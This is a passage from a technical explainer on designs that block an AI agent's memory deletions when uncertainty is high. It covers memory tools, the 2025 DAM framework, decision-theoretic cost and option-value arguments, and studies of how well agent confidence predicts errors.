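# Blocking memory deletion when an AI agent is uncertain: designs, evidence and failures

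## How agents delete memories and what an uncertainty veto does

An uncertainty veto blocks the deletion of an AI agent's notes when the estimated uncertainty about that deletion exceeds a threshold. The agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account. It keeps notes between tasks, such as a client's address, last month's decision or a rule the user set. From time to time, the agent or a routine attached to it tidies these notes and deletes some of them.

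Suppose a consultant tells an AI assistant "never email the client without approval", and the assistant stores the sentence. For four months, no task involves emailing the client. A clean-up step then correctly finds that the sentence hasn't been used and proposes deleting it. Deleting it would be a mistake, because the rule will matter when the assistant is next about to email the client, which may be next week. An entry like this, which limits what the agent may do, is a stored constraint. Clean-up based on use is poorly suited to stored constraints, because a prohibition can be in effect for months without leaving any sign of use.

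### Operations on agent memory

Agent memory is information an agent stores outside the model and can read back in later steps or sessions. It is often stored in a folder of text files. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* for Claude models gives the model a directory and six commands to view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename files. The model requests these operations and the developer's application carries them out, so the application could check a deletion before executing it.

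By default, there are almost no checks on deletion. The documented delete command returns an error if the path does not exist, and the application should refuse to delete the root directory. Otherwise, the command deletes the file, or the folder and everything in it. Anthropic also advises developers to periodically delete memory files that have not been accessed in a long time. If the email rule is in its own file and no session has opened that file since spring, developers following this advice would delete it.

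Mem0, a memory system that developers attach to their agents, once left the choice of operation to a language model. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described the procedure. A model extracts candidate facts from each new exchange. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar memories, and the model then picks one of four operations:

- ADD, if the store holds nothing equivalent.
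- UPDATE, if the fact enriches an existing memory.
- DELETE, if the fact contradicts an existing memory.
- NOOP, meaning do nothing, if the store needs no change.

Here contradiction triggers deletion, whereas in the running example disuse did. This does not make the email rule any safer. If the consultant says "just email her the draft", a model could treat that one-off permission as a contradiction and delete the standing prohibition.

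Mem0 has since given this up. According to its migration guide, *Platform*, automatic extraction now only adds facts and never overwrites or deletes them. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that deletes sometimes removed information that became relevant later. The company's score on LongMemEval, a test of recall over long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the redesign, but the redesign also changed retrieval, so the gain is weak evidence about deletion in particular. The number of stored memories now keeps growing. For customers who need a limit, Mem0 suggests expiration dates, periodic clean-up or the delete command that developers can still call, which leaves decisions about deletion to the developer instead of the model.

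Updating a memory often involves deleting the old record. In the algorithm that Chhikara and colleagues published, UPDATE removes the old record from the store and adds the richer one. *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the uncertainty veto, likewise represents an update as a deletion followed by an addition. The memory-update prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, has no update operation, so the model returns one list of entries to delete and another to add. The prompt tells the model to minimize deletion and accepts an empty edit as a valid answer, but it doesn't use a score or threshold to limit deletions.

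Other systems edit records in place. *Uni-Mem* (2026) has separate tools for updating and deleting, but an update also removes the old wording, because it replaces the record's text under the same ID. A gate that checks only operations named "delete" would miss these updates. It would also miss Anthropic's edit command, which removes a passage when the caller supplies no replacement.

When an update consists of a deletion and an addition, a gate can block the deletion but allow the addition. The memory store then holds both "never email the client without approval" and "email the client the weekly report", and the agent has to work out which one to follow.

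### Four events that all get called forgetting

**Permanent deletion** removes a record from the store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this hard deletion and distinguishes it from expiration, which deactivates a record on a schedule, and from soft suppression, which keeps the record but makes it harder to find. Many operations named "delete" are really soft suppression. For example, the delete operation in the prototype memory system that Goel, Lavoie and colleagues built in *HEAMS* (2026) hides entries from search but leaves them in a raw log. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deleted record can also survive in material derived from it.

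Asking for a deletion also doesn't reliably produce one. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems on 100 requests to forget a fact, and the best, their own prototype, carried out 47. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that in most memory systems the request changed nothing. Both results concern deletions that a user requested, not those that a clean-up step makes on its own, but they are a reason to check what a delete command actually does before considering how to guard it.

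**Archiving** takes an entry out of current use but keeps it recoverable. Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, describes forgetting as a series of steps from partly compressing an entry to fully archiving it, with the archived content still available. Designs like this are the main alternative to the veto.

**Loss through compaction** happens when software summarizes or prunes an agent's working text to fit a length limit. A summary might reduce the consultant's email rule to "user wants help with client communications", losing the rule even though nobody proposed deleting it. Anthropic suggests pairing compaction with the memory tool, which stores whatever must survive summarization. The stored copy of the rule may then be the only one left, so deleting it would do more harm.

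In a **failure to retrieve**, the record is still stored, but the search does not return it when the agent needs it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting" and links it to the store's growth, because useful entries rank lower as redundant and outdated ones accumulate. A veto that blocks many deletions adds to that growth, so it could prevent the email rule from being deleted but also make it harder to retrieve.

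Two of these events, permanent deletion and compaction, cannot be undone from within the system. The content can be recovered only from a copy kept elsewhere, such as a backup or the original transcript. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) makes the same distinction: archives and retrieval-backed stores can recover what they set aside, while eviction and summarization cannot, and the choice is usually made before anyone knows what later questions will require. An archived or unretrieved entry can still be restored, but the consequences of acting without it may be irreversible. If the assistant emails the client while the rule is archived, restoring the rule does not unsend the email.

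### Two ways to be wrong

When an entry comes up for deletion, the agent either deletes it or keeps it, and the entry later turns out to matter or not.

| | Entry needed later | Entry not needed later |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | Wrong deletion | Correct deletion |
| **Keep** | Correct retention | Wrong retention |

An agent can make a wrong deletion, removing an entry that a later task needs, or a wrong retention, keeping an entry that should have been deleted, such as an old address, a superseded deadline or a rule the user has withdrawn. Both errors can occur in the same memory store at once. In Orogat's illustration, a system that evicts entries by age deletes a project deadline the user asks about every week but keeps a note about lunch preferences.

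Enough wrong retentions produce stagnant memory, in which outdated or harmful entries pile up. Mem0's add-only system may illustrate the problem. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens and more, it scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions at the one-million-token scale, the lowest of its ten category scores, against 64.1 overall. Keeping both sides of every contradiction could explain the low score, but Mem0 published no BEAM results for its older system, which did delete memories, so the two can't be compared on this benchmark.

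Wrong deletions are also harder to notice than wrong retentions, because a later review can find an entry that is still in the store but not one that has been removed. A wrong deletion may only show up through its effects, such as an email that should not have been sent. Developers who tune a clean-up step using the complaints they receive will tend to see one kind of error more clearly than the other.

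### What the uncertainty score has to get right

At the moment of deletion, nobody knows which column of the table applies. The assistant may be unsure about the email rule because it does not know whether the consultant still works for that client. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. In this case, checking the contract would be enough. The assistant may also be unsure whether the client will call on Tuesday and ask for a document, but no search through the store will settle that. Sun and colleagues are mainly concerned with epistemic uncertainty. They want a system to distinguish an entry of low value from one of unknown value, which a rule based on age or similarity cannot do.

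A score for this uncertainty can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If the score is well calibrated, claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks errors above correct decisions, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct decision, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

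Suppose a clean-up step proposes ten deletions, four of which would remove entries the agent later needs. Read the score as the probability that a deletion is wrong, and let the veto block anything above 0.20. Here are three invented scores:

| Score | On the 4 needed entries | On the 6 unneeded entries | AUROC | Calibrated? | Effect of a 0.20 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | No, too low | Lets all 10 through: 4 wrong deletions |
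| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.0 | No, too high | Blocks all 10: 6 wrong retentions |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Yes | Blocks all 10: 6 wrong retentions |

Score A ranks the proposals perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its values predict about half a wrong deletion (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.46), when the true number is four. Score B overestimates the risk, so the veto blocks every deletion. A threshold of 0.05 for A, or 0.70 for B, would separate the wrong deletions from the correct ones exactly. But a developer can only find those thresholds by checking the scores against deletions whose outcomes are known, and these are scarce.

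Score C is perfectly calibrated, since four deletions in ten are indeed wrong, but it is useless for a veto because any threshold blocks either every deletion or none. Neither good calibration nor a high AUROC is enough by itself to show that a veto based on an agent's confidence would work. Some scores, such as the amount of disagreement among several models, are not probabilities, so calibration means little for them until someone has matched their values to observed error rates.

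### The veto in one line

```
if uncertainty(deletion) > threshold: fallback(entry) else: delete(entry)
```

The line assumes there is a proposer, meaning whatever suggested the deletion. In the running example, the proposer is the clean-up step. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, is a working example of roughly this kind of step. It reads a memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a reorganized copy of the store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries. It leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can discard the result.

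The uncertainty score for a proposed deletion has to measure uncertainty about whether the entry will be needed, which is much harder to estimate than whether it has been used recently. For example, the clean-up step might correctly assign near certainty to the claim that nobody has used the email rule in four months. If the score measures only confidence in that claim, uncertainty is low and the deletion goes through, even if the rule will be needed later.

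The threshold sets how much uncertainty the system tolerates. If the email rule scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.20, the veto blocks the deletion. If the threshold is 0.50, the system deletes the rule. Lowering the threshold can only reduce wrong deletions, but it does so by blocking more deletions overall, which can include correct ones.

The fallback determines what happens to an entry after the veto blocks its deletion. The simplest fallback keeps the entry and moves on. At next month's clean-up, the same evidence produces much the same score, and the veto blocks the deletion again. Epistemic uncertainty falls only when new evidence comes in, so a veto that never leads anyone to look for evidence may leave doubtful entries in place indefinitely. A fallback can instead archive the entry, send it for human review, or run a probe, which is a low-risk check to settle whether the action is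 safe. Here the obvious probe is to ask the consultant whether the rule still holds. For human review, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a choice between automatic memory updates and letting developers review changes before they take effect, although that choice does not depend on how uncertain any particular change is.

The veto can only block proposed deletions, and it cannot remove an outdated entry that the clean-up step missed. If the assistant had lost the email rule when software summarized a long conversation, the veto would have had no proposed deletion to block.

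## The 2025 proposal to block deletion when uncertainty is high

In December 2025, Sun and colleagues at China Telecom's AI institute published Decision-theoretic Agent Memory (DAM), the framework that the uncertainty veto comes from. They objected that most memory systems forget by fixed rules, such as deleting whatever is oldest or least similar to the current query. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) similarly lists recency-based decay and importance thresholds as common methods, alongside some learned ones. Such fixed rules don't account for the harm a deletion may cause months later. A system built on DAM would estimate that harm, assess how reliable the estimate is, and hold back deletions when reliability is low.

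Sun and colleagues did not build such a system or report any experiment. In the paper, they describe their contribution as "not a new algorithm" and support the veto only with arguments.

### How DAM reaches a decision

DAM treats memory management as a chain of decisions, each of which changes what the agent has to work with later. Every step follows the same sequence. For the consultant's rule "never email the client without approval", it might go like this:

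1. The system observes its state, S. This can include the current message, a summary of past interactions, and records about the store, such as when the agent last used each entry.
2. A read policy decides what to retrieve. (A policy is a rule that turns a state into an action.) Here it fetches the email rule and a few other notes about the client.
3. Two sub-policies propose changes to the store. One looks for things to add. The other looks for obsolete entries, finds that the email rule has gone unused for four months, and proposes deleting it.
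4. The system attaches two numbers to each proposal: V, an estimate of its long-term value, and Σ (sigma), an estimate of the uncertainty.
5. An aggregate policy weighs the proposals and their numbers together, and decides which changes to make, if any.
6. New information arrives from outside, such as the consultant's next request, and the next step begins from the altered store.

The system has to decide what to keep before it sees the next request, which makes the job much harder. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, where a history contains eight independent yes-or-no facts and someone will later ask about one of them. If the system knows which one, it only has to store one bit, but if it must commit beforehand and cannot look anything up later, it needs all eight. For the same reason, *Learning What to Remember* (2026) argues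 that any test of a forgetting policy must hide the future question from the policy, since a policy that can see the question is doing retrieval, which is easier.

The aim of the whole process is to maximize a discounted total:

```
expected value of  C₀ + γ·C₁ + γ²·C₂ + γ³·C₃ + …
```

C is the contribution of one step. It can include rewards for task success and good retrieval, and penalties for memory growth or risky deletions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later contributions count for less. Sun and colleagues leave its value open, but it can determine whether a stored constraint is kept. Suppose that deleting the email rule is certain to cause a loss of 50 points 100 steps from now. With γ = 0.999, the loss counts as 45 points now. With γ = 0.95, it counts as 0.3 points, so a system that could gain one point now by deleting the rule would delete it.

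V is supposed to estimate this total for a proposed change. To learn V from experience, a system has to connect a deletion with a result that may come much later, a credit-assignment problem that Sun and colleagues call a critical hurdle. Their example is a constraint deleted at step 0 and a hallucination (a false statement by the model) at step 100. *MemCredit* (2026) addresses a shorter-term version of the problem. It estimates how much a memory helps with the current decision by intervening on the memories available to the agent, then uses the results to train an estimator that needs less computation. This gives credit for using a memory now, but a deletion decision requires an estimate of the credit for keeping it for a later task.

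Even a good estimate of V is worth computing only if its benefit outweighs the computation it requires. Sun and colleagues concede that evaluating every possible change at every step may be infeasible in a busy system, and suggest using simple rules to pick which proposals to evaluate fully. Lin and colleagues worked out when choosing memories by estimated value is guaranteed to beat choosing them by frequency of use. The available improvement must exceed the sum of twice the largest estimation error, the extra overhead of making the choice, and any shortfall in the search for the best option. If estimates can be off by 1 point and the extra overhead is half a point, the improvement must be above 2.5 points even with a perfect search. Below that, choosing by frequency might still do better.

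For the last stage, Sun and colleagues suggest three ways for the aggregate policy to combine V and Σ. It could optimize under constraints, rank the proposals with a penalty for risk, or apply a "threshold-based veto" to high-uncertainty operations, particularly irreversible ones such as deletion. Although the veto is optional here, they later write that the framework relies on Σ to veto high-risk actions. They do not set a threshold or say what should happen to an entry after a veto.

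Sun and colleagues also leave the read policy without a V or a Σ, on the grounds that retrieval does not permanently change the store. But the assistant may send an email after a poor search, and that cannot be undone. Poor retrieval can also lead to a wrong deletion. If the read policy does not fetch the client's current contract, the system may classify the email rule as obsolete with full confidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a change depends on what the agent has just retrieved, and list joint training of the two policies as an open problem.

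### Two meanings of the uncertainty score

When Sun and colleagues introduce the architecture, they describe Σ as a measure of confidence in the value prediction, but their formal definition says it captures uncertainty "in the policy's decision to propose" the action. These can differ, because a system can have little uncertainty about proposing to delete an entry and a lot about the value of deleting it.

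One measure of uncertainty mentioned in the proposal is ensemble disagreement, which means running several versions of a model and seeing how far their outputs differ. Suppose five versions of the clean-up step review the email rule, and all five propose deleting it because nobody has used it for months. If Σ measures doubt about the choice, it is zero and the deletion goes through. But when the five versions estimate the value of the deletion, four answer +5 and one answers −15. The average is +1, which still favors deletion, but the spread is wide, so a veto could block the deletion if Σ measures doubt about the value.

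A veto based on doubt about which entry to delete can also block a harmless deletion. Suppose the store contains two identical copies of the client's address. Two versions of the clean-up step propose deleting the first copy, and three propose deleting the second. This nearly even split would trigger the veto, even though all five score deleting either copy at +1.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn actions from rewards, already separate these quantities. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) measures "policy uncertainty" and "value uncertainty" separately, each from the disagreement among several sub-models. It also warns that a low probability for an action does not necessarily mean high uncertainty, since there may be no single correct action. The duplicate addresses are an example of this.

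For preventing wrong deletions, doubt about the value is the better interpretation of uncertainty, because the harm comes from a deletion's consequences. It is probably also harder to measure. A model can output its confidence in a choice immediately, but checking a value estimate means waiting to see what the deletion led to. Sun and colleagues leave open which measure would be most reliable and call for benchmarks that test V and Σ directly, separately from the agent's final performance.

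### When deletion costs less than keeping

A simple cost comparison gives an idea of how accurate these estimates have to be. Let p be the chance that the agent will need an entry over some period, such as the next year. Let L be the loss if the entry is gone when the agent needs it, and c the cost of keeping it for that period, including storage and the clutter it adds to searches. Keeping the entry costs c for certain. Deleting it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of deletion is p × L. Deleting is the cheaper choice only if

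```
p × L < c,   or equivalently   p < c / L
```

Suppose that losing the email rule when it matters would be 50 times as bad as keeping it. The cut-off is then 1/50, so the assistant should delete the rule only if the chance of needing it is below 2%.

The threshold depends on the entry. For a note about lunch preferences, where L might be 2, the assistant could delete at any probability below 0.50. The threshold of 0.20 used earlier for the email rule would be right only if L were 5. A developer who applies one threshold to the whole store will therefore block too many deletions of trivial notes and allow too many deletions of important rules. Lin and colleagues similarly note that when an agent needs two facts equally often, a change in how harmful an error about one of them would be can by itself change which fact is worth keeping.

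Their paper also contains a more general version of the rule that allows for an agent keeping an entry and still misusing it. Language models sometimes ignore instructions they can see. If the assistant would break the stored email rule 30% of the time, keeping it averts only 70% of the expected loss. Storing the email rule is therefore worth less, and the cut-off rises from 0.02 to 1/(0.7 × 50), or about 0.029.

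*MemoWM* (2026) makes nearly the same comparison for agents with a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change. Such an agent can leave a fact out of memory if the world model will predict it correctly anyway. The expected loss from leaving it out is the chance of a wrong prediction times the average damage a wrong prediction does, and the agent weighs this loss against a penalty for storing the fact. *MemoWM* also notes that judging items one at a time can miss interactions between omissions. Deletions can interact in the same way. If the store contains the email rule twice, each copy is safe to delete as long as the other remains, but a clean-up step that scores them separately could delete both.

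Now suppose the estimate of p is wrong. With L = 50 and c = 1, two fairly small errors are enough to reverse the decision:

| | Risk underestimated | Risk overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted p | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Predicted cost of deleting | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Decision (keeping costs 1) | Delete | Keep |
| True p | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| True cost of deleting | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Avoidable cost per entry | 1.5 | 0.75 |

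If 1,000 entries had underestimated risk, the system would delete them all, and the agent would later need 50 of them. The total loss would be 2,500, compared with 1,000 for keeping them all. If 1,000 entries had overestimated risk, the system would keep them all, for a total loss of 1,000. Deleting them would have led to a loss of 250, because the agent would have needed only five.

Sun and colleagues describe the same trade-off. If Σ underestimates the risk of deletion, the system falls back into the "brittle behavior of heuristics", and if it overestimates the risk, memory becomes stagnant. In the table, prediction errors of only 4 and 4.5 percentage points are enough to cause these problems, though errors of that size would look excellent on most tests of a model's confidence.

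They would also be hard to detect. A developer needs roughly 750 deletions with known outcomes to confirm that a group of deletions goes wrong about 2% of the time, give or take one percentage point at 95% confidence. Good calibration for predictions made with 80% confidence is not enough, because the decision depends on telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk. Developers could instead set the threshold directly from labelled examples, but someone would still have to check the outcomes of those examples.

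### Why uncertainty can count beyond the expected value

The cost rule has no separate term for uncertainty and doesn't seem to need one. Suppose the clean-up step assigns equal probability to a 0.1% and a 5% chance of needing the email rule. The average is 2.55%, which is above the cut-off, so the system keeps the rule. That average already accounts for the uncertainty, so if V is a proper expected value, blocking a deletion because Σ is high seems to count the same risk twice.

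Economists worked out an answer in a 1970s debate about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs will justify restricting an activity in some important cases. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar conclusion, using the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases only one choice is permanent; a city that keeps its forest this year, for example, can still build the motorway next year.

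Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a model with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and decide again in the second period. The value of the preserved land is uncertain now but will be known by the start of the second period. An owner who commits now has to choose the option that is better on average, while one who waits can choose whichever turns out to be better. On average, the choice made with this information does at least as well as the choice made without it, and the difference is the option value. (Economists often call it quasi-option value, because "option value" has an older and separate meaning.) This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

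This example applies it to memory, with a new set of invented numbers. An old entry clutters the store. Deleting it would gain 6 if it is obsolete, which has a 60% chance, and lose 8 if the agent still needs it, which has a 40% chance.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 | +0.4 |
| Wait at a cost of 1, learn the truth, delete only if obsolete | 0.6 × 6 − 1 | +2.6 |
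| Wait at a cost of 1, learn nothing, then delete | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |

Deleting now has a positive expected value, so a system that used only V would delete the entry. Waiting is much better if the agent learns the truth in the meantime, because it can then avoid the loss of 8. If deletion were instead certain to gain 0.4, V would be the same, but waiting would only waste time because there would be nothing to find out. Σ can therefore distinguish between deletions that have the same V but should be handled differently.

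Waiting is useful only if the decision-maker learns something from it, as Fisher states explicitly for the land model. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that further information cannot resolve. In the memory example, waiting beats immediate deletion only if the chance of learning the truth is above about 31%, because waiting subtracts 1 from the expected value and learning the truth adds 3.2. A veto that keeps the entry and tries again each month until the truth is known can do far worse. If each wait subtracts 1 and has a 10% chance of revealing the truth, the agent will wait ten rounds on average, and the expected value falls to 3.6 − 10 = −6.4.

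A threshold on Σ is at best a rough proxy for what the option-value argument requires. Σ measures how little the system knows now, while option value depends on how much it will learn before the decision becomes urgent. A note about a Friday meeting may be highly uncertain on Wednesday, but the uncertainty will be gone by Saturday. A note reading "he prefers the other version", with nothing to show who or what it refers to, may be just as uncertain and stay that way. A veto based on Σ alone would treat the two alike, although the meeting note is the better candidate for waiting. For the email rule, the assistant can improve the odds of resolving the uncertainty by asking the consultant, which takes a small, known amount of effort, instead of waiting for an unknown length of time.

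Lin and colleagues applied Arrow and Fisher's idea to agent memory to measure the value of being able to look something up later. In their example, scaled up here to whole numbers, keeping a route to an archived receipt reduces the agent's net benefit by 1, and reading the receipt reduces it by 8. Reading also adds either 4 or 12, with equal probability, depending on the task. On average, an agent that reads the receipt only when doing so adds 12 gains 1, while an agent that reads it every time loses 1. Here too, the gain comes from seeing the task first and then reading the evidence only when that raises the net benefit.

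There is some evidence that people behave as this theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave subjects investment choices and varied how much information they could expect before later decisions. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more take positions that are easier to reverse. A language model deleting its notes may not show the same restraint as these human subjects unless prompted to.

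Three objections limit how far the argument supports a veto. The first is that the useful information may only come from taking the irreversible step. Charlier showed in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for caution can disappear under this condition, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Memory deletion raises a similar problem. If the assistant has always had the email rule in view, only working without it, not waiting, can show whether the assistant would have asked for approval anyway. A developer can test this by hiding the entry in a trial run, although an ecologist cannot do the same with a released organism.

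Another objection is that waiting can cause permanent harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy: postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending, but warming continues and may also be irreversible. An agent that keeps a client's old address while it waits for confirmation might send a confidential document there. In the land model, preservation keeps every option open, but keeping a harmful memory entry does not always do so.

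The remaining objection is that option value, though never negative in Fisher's model, may be too small to matter. The OECD chapter reports few attempts to measure it. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, researchers found that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay in total. Sun and colleagues' paper gives no comparable estimate for agent memory. If agent memory resembles the Costa Rican forests, a developer would gain more from better estimates of p and L than from adding a veto to poor ones.

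### Risk that builds up over repeated reviews

The calculations so far treat deletion as a single decision, but clean-up steps run repeatedly. An entry kept this month is reviewed again next month, while a deleted entry is never reconsidered. Sun and colleagues emphasize that deletion is irreversible, but they don't work out its large effect on the error rate over time.

If a clean-up step has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting a needed entry at each review, and the reviews are independent, the entry has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 reviews. A reviewer that is right about needed entries 99% of the time will therefore eventually delete most of them. An agent that tidies its notes once a month would take more than eight years to reach 100 reviews, but one that tidies them after every session might take a few weeks.

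| Chance of wrong deletion per review | Needed entries surviving 100 reviews |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Later reviews, by contrast, can correct wrong retentions. Suppose the veto blocks 70% of correct deletions. An obsolete entry then has a 30% chance of removal at each review, and if the reviews are independent, only about 3% of obsolete entries will be left after ten. Obsolete entries do some damage until they are removed, but their eventual removal is a reason to accept many more wrong retentions than wrong deletions in any single review.

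Real reviews are unlikely to be independent, because the same evidence tends to produce the same judgment. If every review repeated the first one exactly, the 99% of needed entries that survived the first review would survive all the others. With a 1% error rate, the share that survives is probably between 37% and 99%, depending on how much changes between reviews. Each review adds some risk of deleting a needed entry, because models often vary their answers to the same question and a new conversation can make an old rule look more or less relevant.

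If later reviews repeated the first one's decisions, the 70% of obsolete entries that the strict veto kept from deletion would also stay in the store. New evidence could get them deleted, and so could random variation between reviews, but that variation would also put the email rule at risk in every review. For at least 98% of needed entries to survive 100 independent reviews, the chance of wrongly deleting each one has to be no more than about 0.02% per review. Running the clean-up less often would also help, because each entry would go through fewer reviews.

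## How well agents' confidence predicts their errors

A veto needs an uncertainty score for each proposed deletion, but Sun and colleagues did not specify which signal should supply it. Researchers have since measured several candidates on working agents. Most of these studies scored whether a whole task succeeded rather than whether a single deletion was safe, so they offer only indirect evidence about an uncertainty veto.

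### Six signals and what they would measure

Suppose again that the clean-up step proposes deleting "never email the client without approval".

The cheapest signal is **token probabilities**. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, describe several ways to turn these into a score. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole output, which penalizes length, so a common alternative is the geometric mean:

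```
(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)
```

If a delete command has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product of the probabilities is 0.35 and their geometric mean is 0.9. Neither score requires an extra model call, but the provider has to expose the probabilities, and providers of closed models often don't. For the email rule, the score measures how predictable the wording of the delete command was, which has little to do with whether the rule still matters.

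**Confidence stated in words** is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model gives alongside its action or in a separate call. In a variant called P(True), developers ask the model whether its work succeeded and read off the probability of the token "True". This takes a few tokens or one extra pass. The meaning of the number depends on whether the question is about past use or future need. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) cites studies of models' internals in which stated confidence tracked a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. If the clean-up step has already produced the conclusion "unused, so obsolete", a high number may mostly reflect commitment to that conclusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) splits the number into confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request. A model could then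 report high confidence in how to remove the file but high uncertainty about whether the consultant wants it gone.

**Agreement among repeated samples** is measured by running the same step several times with some randomness. If the clean-up step deletes the rule in nine runs out of ten, agreement is 90%. For longer tasks, researchers compare which tools each run used, or ask another model whether two runs reached the same outcome. According to *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026), this usually costs five to ten times as much as a single run. The trial runs would also need copies of the store, because a real deletion in the first run would change the store for the others. Agreement measures how consistently the clean-up step reaches the same proposal. Because every run is given the same four months of disuse as evidence, the runs can all make the same mistake, which produces high agreement on a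 wrong proposal.

**Semantic entropy** also uses repeated samples, but it groups them by meaning, so "this rule is out of date" and "the restriction has lapsed" count as the same answer. The entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all groups, where p is the fraction of samples in each group. Suppose six of ten samples fall into the group "obsolete", three into "still applies" and one into "can't tell". The entropy is about 1.3 bits, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 1.6 for an even three-way split. The grouping requires computation beyond that needed to generate the samples. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers about the rule's status vary, which is more relevant to a veto than agreement about a command.

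**Disagreement among several models** can be measured on their decisions or their value estimates, as in the earlier example of five clean-up versions. It requires at least one call per model. Separate models may miss different things, but if they all receive only the usage log, they could all favor deletion for the same bad reason. Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison did not include this signal, so less evidence supports its use for agents.

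Finally, a **trained calibrator** learns from labelled cases how to convert other signals into a probability. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run, such as how confidence changed between steps. They fed these into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1. The regression takes almost no computation once trained, but someone has to label the runs. A calibrator for deletions would need a record of past deletions with known outcomes to estimate how often those with similar features turned out to be wrong.

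### Confidence halfway through a task and at the end

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on hard questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and open pages, and they stated their confidence at every step.

Halfway through the runs, the agents' mean confidence was 77.05%, but only 30.77% of runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.4629. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by band size. Here it nearly equals the difference between mean confidence and the success rate, which means the agents were overconfident in practically every band. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 64.99% and the ECE to 0.3422,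 which is still large.

The agents' confidence was also poor at ranking failures above successes until the end of the run. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, including results from TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

| Progress through run | Research questions, mean | GLM-4.7, terminal | Qwen3.5-122B, terminal | Qwen3.5-27B, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |
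| 50% | 0.60 | 0.717 | 0.781 | 0.655 |
| 70% | – | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| 90% | below 0.70 | – | – | – |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.789 | 0.866 | 0.851 |

Stated confidence did best among the signals that need only one run. Li and colleagues also tested consistency measures on two of the models, using eight runs per question. These generally did worse than confidence stated at the end of a run, although a version of semantic entropy did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

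The weak results halfway through a run don't seem to come from how Li and colleagues asked for confidence. The pattern was the same whether the model wrote its confidence after its reasoning or gave it in a separate call. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Li and colleagues think the results are weak because agents often change direction, and confidence in an abandoned line of search predicts little about the final answer. On BrowseComp, 86.8% of runs contained at least one detected switch.

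Agents changed direction less often on the terminal tasks, where commands leave lasting changes and earlier steps constrain later ones. Deleting a note is also a lasting change, so the terminal columns may be the better guide to memory deletion. But a terminal agent usually finds out within the same task whether a command worked, whereas the loss of the email rule may go unnoticed for months.

Li and colleagues also tested fixed thresholds, flagging a run as a likely failure if its confidence was below 0.8 or 0.9. On average, 62% of runs failed. Their average precision and recall work out to roughly these numbers per 100 runs:

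| Stage and threshold | Failures flagged (of 62) | Successes flagged (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, 0.8 | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway, 0.9 | 60 | 33 |
| End, 0.8 | 29 | 2 |
| End, 0.9 | 47 | 6 |

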